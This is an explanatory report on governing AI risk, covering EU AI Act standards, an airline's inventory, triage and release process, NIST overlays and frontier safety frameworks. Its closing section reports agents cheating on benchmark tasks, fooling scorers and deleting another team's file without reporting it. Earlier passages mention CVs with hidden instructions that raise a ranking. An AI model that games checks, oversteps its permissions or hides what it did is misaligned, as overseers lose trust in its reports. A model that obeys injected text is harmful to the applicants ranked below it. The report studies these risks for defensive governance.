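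A standard has this effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. EN 18286 has completed this process and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 under Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The draft for Article 9 does not have this status. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated since publication, reports that EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act as of 21 October.

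The hiring tool's supplier can therefore rely on EN 18286 for its quality management system, but has to show for itself that it has managed the tool's risks properly. It could use the draft standard on risk management as a guide, though the final text may differ. The draft relies on another unfinished standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence, but it still gives the unelected people who write the standards considerable influence over how companies protect fundamental rights. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standard-writers work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

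### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Companies had some reason to expect ISO/IEC 42001 to fill this role. In January 2024, the law firm DLA Piper (2024) wrote that the European standards bodies were expected to adopt it and that it would become a harmonised standard. The Commission instead asked for a new standard, because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires.

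In May 2024, Josep Soler Garrido of the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), presenting alongside Evas, had already identified the problem in ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894. He found that the two standards differed from the Act in their objectives and definition of risk, covered products only to a limited extent, contained more guidance than requirements, and left technical gaps. The later JRC brief called for standards centred on systems and products to complement existing international documents, which centre on organisations.

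Suppose the hiring tool's supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its managers have applied the company's own criteria and accepted the risk to people with gaps in employment. An auditor could find this process in order, but Article 9 would also require the supplier to show that it had reduced the risk by design as far as technically feasible. An authority could ask why the supplier had not simply deleted the employment dates.

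EN 18286 shares part of this limitation. It gives a presumption of conformity for the provider's quality management system, but the tool must still meet the Act's separate requirements, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

The certificate can still save work. *ISO/IEC 42001 and EU AI Act* by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and governance professionals, recommends using the two together, with the Act defining what a company must achieve and the standard providing a structure for doing it. JRC also notes that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant to the Act. A certified supplier would need to compare its management system with Article 17, add what is missing and build a separate file for each high-risk product.

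### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies to the hiring tool yet, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
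| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new dates come from the European Parliament's timeline, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the Annex III date. Late standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extension to August 2025. According to the European Union's amending regulation, the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements also made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

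The supplier should start before late 2027, because design decisions and test results are hard to reconstruct if nobody recorded them. The 2024 text exempted most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives suppliers an incentive to sell early and change little, so an employer buying in 2027 should ask whether the supplier will meet the new requirements anyway.

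### Systems that change after sale

Critics object that product rules suit things that stay the same after they leave the factory, such as toys. A hiring tool may run on a different model a few months after it passes a test. Bisconti and Galisai favour technical standards, but they list several features of AI that make standards hard to apply, including varying outputs, frequent model updates, and data in use that drifts away from the test data. One evaluation at launch is therefore not enough, but a full evaluation after every change may cost too much.

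They propose deciding in advance which changes need which response. A standard would separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what it should test at intervals, and what requires a formal reassessment. Repeated tests would also no longer have to give identical outputs, as long as the measured result stays within a stated range.

The hiring tool's supplier could rerun its 2,000 pairs of CVs after each model update and reassess the tool if the gap causes rejection in more than 20 pairs. If an update raised the true rate from 0.5% to 2%, the test would find about 40 such pairs and almost certainly trigger a reassessment. If the rate rose only to 1.2%, the test would miss the change about one time in four, so a supplier that wants to detect small changes needs more pairs. A new use, such as choosing staff for promotion, would require a reassessment regardless of the test result.

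Employers can also watch for problems, but they may need health data to find out whether a tool disadvantages disabled applicants, and EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to process it in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers.

The Act already contains much of this answer. Article 9 requires a continuous risk management process, and the 2024 text lets the provider of a system that keeps learning plan certain changes in advance and make them without a new conformity assessment. The objection is therefore weak against the law as written but stronger against how it is applied. Bisconti and Galisai propose a design for the standards but do not test it, and a provider that sets its own triggers can set them too high.

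A product assessment starts from an intended purpose, which is a problem for general-purpose models because they can serve almost any purpose. The Act therefore applies Article 9 to the system that someone builds for a high-risk use, and gives the model's developer separate duties. Some of these duties are organisational, such as allocating responsibility for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses. JRC expects the standards for high-risk systems to work for those that contain a general-purpose model.

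This works reasonably well for a specialist supplier that rents a model and can test the finished hiring tool thoroughly, even though it cannot inspect the model's training data. It works much less well for a small employer whose recruiter pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to comply with Articles 9 and 17. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help, but Steptoe notes an exception where that provider has expressly prohibited turning the system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them. The employer would do better to forbid this use of the chatbot, or to buy a tool from a supplier that accepts the provider's duties.

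## How organisation-wide rules and application findings are connected

An employer can stop recruiters from pasting CVs into a general chatbot only if it finds out about such uses and someone has the authority to decide on them. Many organisations handle this with a repeating process in which they apply general rules to each application and report what the team learns to the people who write the rules. The table shows a typical version, run by a small AI governance office.

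| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | A team's plan to build, buy or use an AI application | An entry with a purpose, an owner, a supplier and the underlying model | The governance office decides whether the entry is complete |
| 2. Triage | Answers to a few factual questions | A risk tier | A fixed rule, which the governance office can override |
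| 3. Depth of assessment | The tier | A list of required assessments and reviewers | Company policy |
| 4. Inherited controls | The controls the organisation already runs | Controls the application can rely on, and gaps its team must fill | The owner of each shared control |
| 5. Threat model and impact assessment | The application's design, data, users and test results | Fixes, and the risks that remain | The application team, with a reviewer from outside it |
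| 6. Release decision | The remaining risks and the organisation's limits | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal | A named manager, or someone more senior if the risk exceeds the manager's limit |
| 7. Risk register | The accepted risks and any conditions | Entries that leaders can compare | Risk staff write them; leaders choose which to act on |
| 8. Reassessment | A change, an incident or a review date | A return to step 2 | The application's owner or the governance office |

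Suppose the airline with the refund chatbot has 39 AI applications and wants to buy a fortieth, the hiring tool that marks applicants down for gaps in employment.

### Getting onto the list

The recruitment manager registers the tool before signing the contract. The entry includes the model the tool runs on, because otherwise nobody can later tell which other applications depend on the same model.

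Most US federal agencies have to keep such a list, update it at least once a year and publish a version of it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The document's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. If the airline copied that definition, it would not list the assistant in its office software, even though a recruiter could easily use it to rank CVs.

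Teams also forget to register AI applications, so the airline should compare the inventory with its contracts and payments. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration left a fraud-detection pilot out of its inventory. The article links the pilot to a $300,000 contract, which the agency would have found by searching its purchases.

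### Sorting applications by risk

Triage has to be quick. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes interviews that the cloud company AWS held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Several of these organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop requesting it. AWS benefits when companies adopt AI faster, but the problem is plausible.

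The Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to sort its projects by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls.

Microsoft does something similar for its own releases, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software then gives them the requirements that apply. Factual questions suit people who are not risk specialists. A recruitment manager knows whether a tool reads job applications but may not know whether it counts as "high-risk". Microsoft holds a separate *Sensitive Use* review if foreseeable use or misuse of a system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The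 recruitment manager's tool would need this review because it affects life opportunities.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks instead sort models by *materiality*, which depends on a model's purpose and on how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than keep track of it and monitor its performance. Because the guidance defines model risk as possible financial harm, an airline that used this test could rank the hiring tool near the bottom, although Microsoft's criteria would put it near the top.

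OMB calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. It presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, including pre-employment screening and detecting fraud against government services. An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing, and that officer can reverse the decision at any time.

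In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy on federal hiring, gave agencies a narrow reading of this rule. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM generally does not consider AI that evaluates applicants to be high-impact. OPM reasons that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Agencies can then skip the required testing, impact assessment and monitoring. For uses that are still high-impact, OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* tells agencies to apply the required practices or request a waiver.

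OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argues that agencies were too cautious when they treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. His criticism is reasonable for tools that only draft job announcements. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replies that summaries and recommendations can strongly influence a decision even when a person makes it. Under OMB's text, a use of AI can also be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

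The airline's recruiters plan to read only the top 50 applications for each job. Nobody would independently review the rest, so the ranking would decide the outcome for those applicants, and the tool would be high-impact for them even by OPM's reasoning. The airline's triage form should therefore include a question about what happens to people whose cases no employee reviews.

Teams have an incentive to give answers that lead to less work. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to its triage, and the airline could recheck a random sample of its 30 low-tier applications. If 3 of the 30 belong in a higher tier, rechecking 6 would find at least one of them about half the time.

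### How the tier sets the work

The airline might use three tiers, each of which adds to the requirements of the tier below.

| Tier | Example | Required before release | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that drafts notes of internal meetings | Inventory entry, approved supplier, inherited controls | Team manager |
| Middle | The refund chatbot | Threat model, and tests against stated limits | Head of the department |
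| High | The hiring tool | Impact assessment, independent reviewer, appeals process, monitoring plan | Senior executive |

The work saved on low-tier tools matters because full assessments take a lot of effort. Microsoft lists extra development effort, slower software, and the work of logging and human approval among the drawbacks of threat modelling for AI and the resulting controls.

OMB has only two tiers. Agencies that use high-impact AI must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback from users and the public. Microsoft applies core requirements to every model, platform and application, and extra ones to particular scenarios, such as agents. When it deploys other companies' AI applications, it also prohibits a category of restricted uses.

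### Controls that an application inherits

An *inherited control* is one that the organisation runs once and many applications rely on. For example, the airline's security department already manages staff logins, stores logs and checks suppliers. If 40 teams each built their own versions, they would spend more and some would do it badly. The hiring team records which inherited controls it uses, so that it can concentrate on what those controls don't cover.

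NIST's planned control overlays apply this idea to the security of AI systems. They draw on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, and on *baselines*, which are starting selections from the catalogue for systems of a given sensitivity. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* gives five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
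- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a tool that scores job applicants
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST adopted the new federal term for AI. The planned content did not change.

NIST (2026) outlines how an overlay for predictive AI would work. The overlay assumes that an organisation has already applied the baseline for moderate-impact systems, and lists only the controls that address risks specific to AI. One example is *least privilege*, the rule that people and software get only the access they need. It is already in the baseline, and a company-wide login system may provide much of it. The overlay adds advice to set minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for users. The hiring team would therefore inherit the login system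 but still have to decide, for instance, whether the model may read employees' performance reviews.

The outline has a table of 11 example controls. NIST proposes to adapt the explanatory text for all 11 and to recommend a setting for one, but not to change any of the requirements. This fits NIST's expectation that most of the controls will resemble those for other software, and is a reason to run them centrally. However, one of these general controls is threat modelling by the system's developer, which still requires examining the particular application.

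One of NIST's two worked scenarios is recruitment software that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The organisation updates the model after interviews and hires. The airline's tool is very similar. But the overlays protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the airline could apply every control in the overlay and still reject people because they had taken parental leave.

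The overlays are far from finished. The outline lists 48 further controls that NIST may include, and NIST says this list is incomplete. NIST planned to publish the first two drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 20 October its project page still showed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline from January 2026. The airline can already copy the way the outline separates existing controls from additional ones, but it should not write the provisional list into a supplier's contract.

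A team also has to check that an inherited control covers its application. The airline's login system controls its recruiters' access to CVs, but the supplier's engineers may reach the same CVs through the supplier's accounts.

| Control | What the airline already runs | What the hiring team still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff logins | Decide which recruiters see which CVs, and find out how the supplier's engineers get access |
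| Logging | Central storage for logs | Make sure the tool records every ranking |
| Supplier checks | Financial and security checks | Obtain test results for this tool |
| Fairness testing | Nothing | All of it |

### The release decision

The hiring team then carries out its own threat modelling and impact assessment. Suppose it finds that applicants can hide instructions in a CV to move up the ranking, and that the tool wrongly rejects about 1 applicant in 200, often because of gaps in employment.

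Hidden instructions are also a danger to the airline's complaints tool, which reads documents from strangers. The governance office therefore pays for one filter that removes hidden text from every uploaded file, and both applications use it. The filter will not stop every injection, but the finding about the first application has also improved the complaints tool.

The wrongful rejections affect whether the airline can release the tool. Suppose the board has set a limit of 1 in 1,000 for wrong decisions about people's jobs. The executive responsible for recruitment has no authority to accept the tool's rate of 1 in 200, so she has to get the tool improved, ask the board for an exception or drop the project. She asks the supplier to delete employment dates before the model receives a CV. To be 95% confident that the new rate is below 1 in 1,000, recruiters would have to check about 3,000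 applications and find no wrongful rejections. She therefore approves a trial in which recruiters read every application and the ranking affects no one until they have finished this check.

OMB requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk of a high-impact use. Someone in the agency who took no part in the development must first review the impact assessment, and the person signing receives any comments. OMB also encourages agencies to choose a signer who is accountable for the project's results. That official knows what the project is for but also wants it to succeed, and can sign despite the reviewer's objections. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes a stronger check called "effective challenge", in which the experts who criticise a model need enough standing in the bank to get it changed, as well as knowledge and independence. The airline could achieve this by letting the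 reviewer send a disputed decision to the board.

Microsoft gives a real example in its account of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send e-mails and schedule meetings for users of Microsoft 365. The agent's ability to act on its own triggered a Sensitive Use review. The reviewers identified prompt injection, attempts to bypass the safeguards, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks, and the product team designed tests for them. Cowork inherits Microsoft 365's safeguards and can access only what its user can access. This limit is sensible, but an employee with access to too many files passes that access on to the agent. The team also made the agent ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has given permission in the instructions. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It reports that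 the tests showed greater resistance to these risks, but gives no figures.

### The register and the next assessment

Unlike the inventory, which lists applications, the risk register lists risks, so the hiring tool may have several entries in the register, and a single entry, such as the failure of a supplier, may cover many applications. An entry for the hiring tool could read: "Tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants. Owner: head of recruitment. Limit: 1 in 1,000. Review: every January, and whenever the supplier changes the model."

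OMB's definition of a *significant modification* is a good test of when to reassess an application. It covers any change to the application, or to how people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documents misleading. The size of a software update doesn't determine whether it meets this test. The airline may not notice when its supplier introduces a new model, so it also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce new models.

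Incidents are another reason to reassess, and they can expose faults in inherited controls. Outside researchers told Microsoft that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the central Microsoft 365 audit log. A second logging system had recorded the activity, but a company that relied on the audit log alone could not have checked for it. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that customers had suffered harm, and repaired the audit log.

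### How three published processes compare

| | Microsoft | OMB rules for US agencies | Federal Reserve guidance for banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting rule | Factual questions and Sensitive Use criteria | Whether AI is a principal basis for a significant decision | Purpose and importance to the business |
| Independent check | Central review and testing teams | Reviewer from the agency who did not help to develop the system | Independent experts with enough standing to get changes made |
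| Early or limited use | Phased releases | Small certified pilots; waivers from the Chief AI Officer | Use before validation if the need is urgent, with extra controls |
| Generative AI | Included | Included | Outside the scope |
| Force | Company policy | Binding on agencies | Not enforceable by itself |

The bank guidance dates from April 2026 and replaces a 2011 version. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are new and changing quickly, but regulators expect banks to work out suitable controls for them. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information about both. For now, the guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its generative customer chatbot, even if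 the chatbot reaches more people.

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and either retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy reclassified two office assistants as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may well have been correct, because a general assistant is often not a principal basis for decisions. But agencies can also use reclassification to avoid work, so OMB's requirement to publish a justification for such decisions is important.

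Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI releases and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews in the year to June 2026. The process therefore operates on a large scale, but these figures do not cover how often a review changed or stopped a release.

### Turning findings into money

Leaders have to compare the hiring tool's wrongful rejections with a security flaw in the chatbot, and the two teams may describe these problems in different terms. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) proposes expressing such findings in monetary terms. He sorts 53 specific threats into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift, supply chain and theft of intellectual property. He links each domain to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal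 and reputation.

For the hiring tool, the method would work roughly like this.

1. The team examines how exposed the system is.
2. It finds the matching threat. A gap in employment can stand in for parenthood or illness, so "proxy discrimination" in the biases domain fits.
3. It writes a specific scenario, such as "rejected parents sue the airline".
4. It estimates how often this could happen and what it would cost, using experts and past data. It represents controls as reductions in either number.
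5. A computer simulates thousands of possible years, drawing events and costs at random from those estimates. The airline uses the spread of yearly losses to decide how much money to set aside.

Huwyler suggests a reserve at the 95% level, for example, meaning an amount that would cover the losses in 95 years out of 100.

There are strong reasons to do this. A board cannot set a budget or buy insurance based on a rating of "Serious", and Huwyler is right that coloured risk charts can give arbitrary results. His categories also give lawyers and engineers a shared vocabulary.

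The loss estimates have little support, because the paper contains no worked loss figure and whoever applies the method has to supply the frequencies and costs. Huwyler's main test was to classify 133 incidents from a public database, reported between May and November 2025. Every incident fitted one of his domains, with 61% in misuse and 27% in unreliable outputs, which shows that the categories are broad enough. The test does not measure what an incident costs or how often a hiring tool discriminates, since the database does not count the tools that caused no incident. Huwyler suspects that biases and drift rarely reach the database because companies do not disclose them, although he names biases among the most common failures earlier in the paper.

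Some categories also overlap. For example, model extraction appears under both adversarial attacks and theft of intellectual property, so two teams could each enter the same loss.

Much depends on the guesses. Suppose, for example, that a lawsuit over the hiring tool would cost the airline $500,000 and a $30,000 yearly audit would halve the chance of one.

| Guessed chance of a lawsuit each year | Expected yearly loss | Yearly saving from the audit | Worth $30,000? |
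|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 10% | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| 30% | $150,000 | $75,000 | Yes |

Three experts could each choose a different one of these figures in good faith, and a simulation based on any of them would look equally precise. The airline should therefore report the range and show where the decision changes, here at a 12% chance of a lawsuit. Estimates are likely to be better for data breaches, because companies can base them on past costs.

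Like other measures of risk to the organisation, these figures leave out rejected applicants who cost the airline nothing. The register should therefore give the expected number of people harmed as well as the expected loss.

### Forty applications and one shared model

Leaders who add up the risk estimates for each application can be misled even if every estimate is perfect. If each of the airline's 40 applications has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, the expected number of failures is 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 a year, whether or not the failures are related.

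If the 40 applications fail independently, the chance that none fails is 0.98 to the power of 40, or 45%, so the chance that at least one fails is 55%. Suppose instead that all 40 run on one rented model and fail only when it does.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 55% | 2% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.1% | 2% |
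| Chance of all forty | Practically zero | 2% |
| Failures covered by a reserve at the 95% level | 2 | 0 |
| Failures covered by a reserve at the 99% level | 3 | 40 |

Suppose call-centre staff can stand in for up to four failed applications at once. The airline would have more than four fail at once about once in 850 years if failures were independent, but about once in 50 years with the shared model. A register that adds up scores gives the same total in both cases.

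The shared model looks even safer if the airline sets its reserve at the 95% level. The reserve would then be zero, because nothing fails in 98 years out of 100, and the airline would have no money set aside for a year in which everything fails.

Real applications fall between these extremes, because each also has faults of its own. If about half of each application's 2% chance of failure came from the shared model, the chance of five or more failures would be about 1%, still more than eight times what it would be if failures were independent. Inherited controls create the same problem, because if all 40 applications rely on one login system, its failure affects all of them.

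The Federal Reserve's guidance advises banks to assess the risk from each model and from all their models together, including risk from shared data, assumptions and methods. The airline can do this by sorting its inventory by supplier, model and shared control, and giving each major dependency its own entry in the risk register. The entry for the rented model would record a 2% chance per year of a failure that stops 40 applications. This risk needs an owner above the application teams, since no team can fix it alone.

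That owner might move 20 applications to a second supplier. If each supplier's model has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of losing all 40 applications falls from 2% to 0.04%. The chance of losing at least 20 rises from 2% to about 4%, and the expected number of failures stays at 0.8. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well the airline could cope without 20 applications, and on whether the suppliers' failures are independent. If both suppliers run their models in the same data centre, much of the original risk remains despite the cost of a second contract.

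## How AI laboratories divide risk between company, model and product

An airline that runs 40 applications on one rented model can assess everything it has built around the model, but it can't examine how the supplier trained the model. The companies that develop the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, assess the model itself, which adds a level of assessment between the organisation and the application.

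The model needs its own assessment because some harms hardly depend on the application. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, it can do so in a homework helper or on an airline's website, unless something stops it. Few customers have the experts to test for this, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try when the laboratory can test the model once, before release.

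| | Company | Model | Product or application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which risks will we take, and who decides? | Could this model contribute to severe harm, whatever people build with it? | What can go wrong when these people use this tool? |
| Who does it | Senior leaders and the board | The laboratory's researchers and outside testers | The product team, at the laboratory or at a customer |
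| Typical document | Safety framework, usage policy | System card, risk report | Threat model, impact assessment |
| Example | Banning some uses of all the company's models | Testing whether a model can attack a well-defended network | Testing whether a chatbot reveals another passenger's booking |

Google has content safety rules and a Prohibited Use Policy for its products, and a separate framework for the newer risks of frontier models (Google, 2026).

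### From a scenario of severe harm to a release decision

AI laboratories use *frontier safety frameworks* to set out how they handle the worst risks. These are company policies, but most of the work they require concerns models. For cyberattacks, the work goes roughly as follows.

1. The laboratory describes a scenario of severe harm, such as criminals with little expertise disabling many hospitals at once.
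2. It sets a capability threshold, meaning what a model would have to be able to do to make the scenario much more likely. One example is carrying out a whole attack on a well-defended network without human help.
3. It evaluates the model against the threshold, often with the safeguards off, to learn what the model could do if someone got around them.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the laboratory adds safeguards. It might block certain requests, restrict who can use the model and protect the model better against theft.
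5. The company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

A threshold can take effect before anyone has proved that a model crosses it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI has since released Astra models, so reaching even the top threshold leads to stronger safeguards but does not necessarily keep a model off the market.

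The three best-known frameworks differ in how they get from the threshold to the decision.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" | Critical Capability Levels |
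| Main evidence | Risk Reports on all deployed models | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A safety case for the model |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. If a model invented a refund policy for an airline, the harm would not meet these criteria, because the airline could reverse it by paying the refund.

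Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers severe risks from powerful models. According to ConductAtlas's summary, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before Google releases a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the latest version as an improvement but its governance section as thin. It also criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

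Anthropic has moved furthest from the five steps. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, matched each capability level with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly, it said, to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes safety goals and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

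The rewrite moves part of the assessment from the model to the company, which should help Anthropic notice risks that several models share, but it also makes Anthropic's promise less definite. A clarification from April 2026 confirms that Anthropic remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it, though Anthropic would have that freedom without the policy.

Evaluation is the weakest of the five steps. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, so they may have underestimated what the models could do. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. One threshold was also ambiguous, because readers could take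 it to mean either that AI doubles the pace of AI progress or that it doubles researchers' productivity. A model could meet one definition and not the other, so Anthropic had to clarify that it meant the pace of progress.

All three frameworks leave out most of the risks that an ordinary company worries about. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, covers only large-scale risks to public safety and national security. That limit is sensible for a document about model releases, as long as customers don't mistake the document for a full assessment of what a model can do wrong.

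### What California and the EU require

Laboratories wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but developers still choose the thresholds in their frameworks.

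The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, a company that signs the safety chapter has to write a framework, assess and reduce "systemic" risks before it puts a model on the market, report on this to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents. OpenAI (2026) explains in a separate document how its practices meet the Californian law and the European code. The company still bases its internal practices on the Preparedness Framework, and some of them go beyond what the law requires.

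### What a customer receives, and what it still has to assess

Suppose the airline wants to move its refund chatbot to a new model. The laboratory gives the airline a system card, usage rules and some built-in safeguards.

A *system card* is the developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has more than 120 pages. About six of them cover cyber tests, with separate results for skills such as attacking websites and networks. The card also covers third-party assessments and the models' ability to do AI research. The airline can use such a card to compare models and learn their general weaknesses, but the laboratory has not tested the model with the airline's refund rules.

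Built-in safeguards mainly protect against misuse. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic introduced automated misuse monitoring in September 2026 for business customers that do not want it to retain their data. Such monitoring might catch someone using the airline's chatbot to write malicious software, but it would not flag a polite, well-written and false answer about refunds.

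| What the airline receives | What it helps with | What the airline still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Choosing a model | Test the model with its own instructions, data and customers' questions |
| Usage rules | Ruling out forbidden uses | Decide whether a permitted use is wise and legal |
| Built-in safeguards | Blocking help with weapons or cyberattacks | Limit the chatbot's access, and check what it promises |

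Whether the airline's chatbot leaks passengers' details depends on the model's permissions, which the laboratory never sees, so a rating for severe cyber capability does not measure this risk. If the chatbot's software lets the model look up any booking, a passenger who enters someone else's booking number may get that person's details from either a weak model or one with the highest cyber rating. If ordinary code releases only the logged-in passenger's bookings, neither model receives anyone else's details.

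The rating matters when the application gives the model powerful tools. A model that can run code on the airline's network can do more damage if it is good at finding weaknesses there, whether an attacker misleads it or it takes a harmful shortcut on its own. The assessor should therefore read the rating together with the list of tools. Laboratories face the same problem with their own products. Microsoft's red team, for example, found flaws that tests of the model alone would have missed.

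### What a model's cheating rate can tell an assessor

Figures on everyday behaviour are closer to what a customer needs. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by fooling the scoring system or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

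| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose the airline plans an agent that resolves complaints by itself, and managers judge it by how many complaints it closes. It could cheat by closing complaints without solving them. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% in the table is a good reason to try the first model before the last. The developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

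But the airline can't take 0.8% as the rate for its own agent, because the figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If handling complaints resembles that one scenario, the airline's rate could be 20%.

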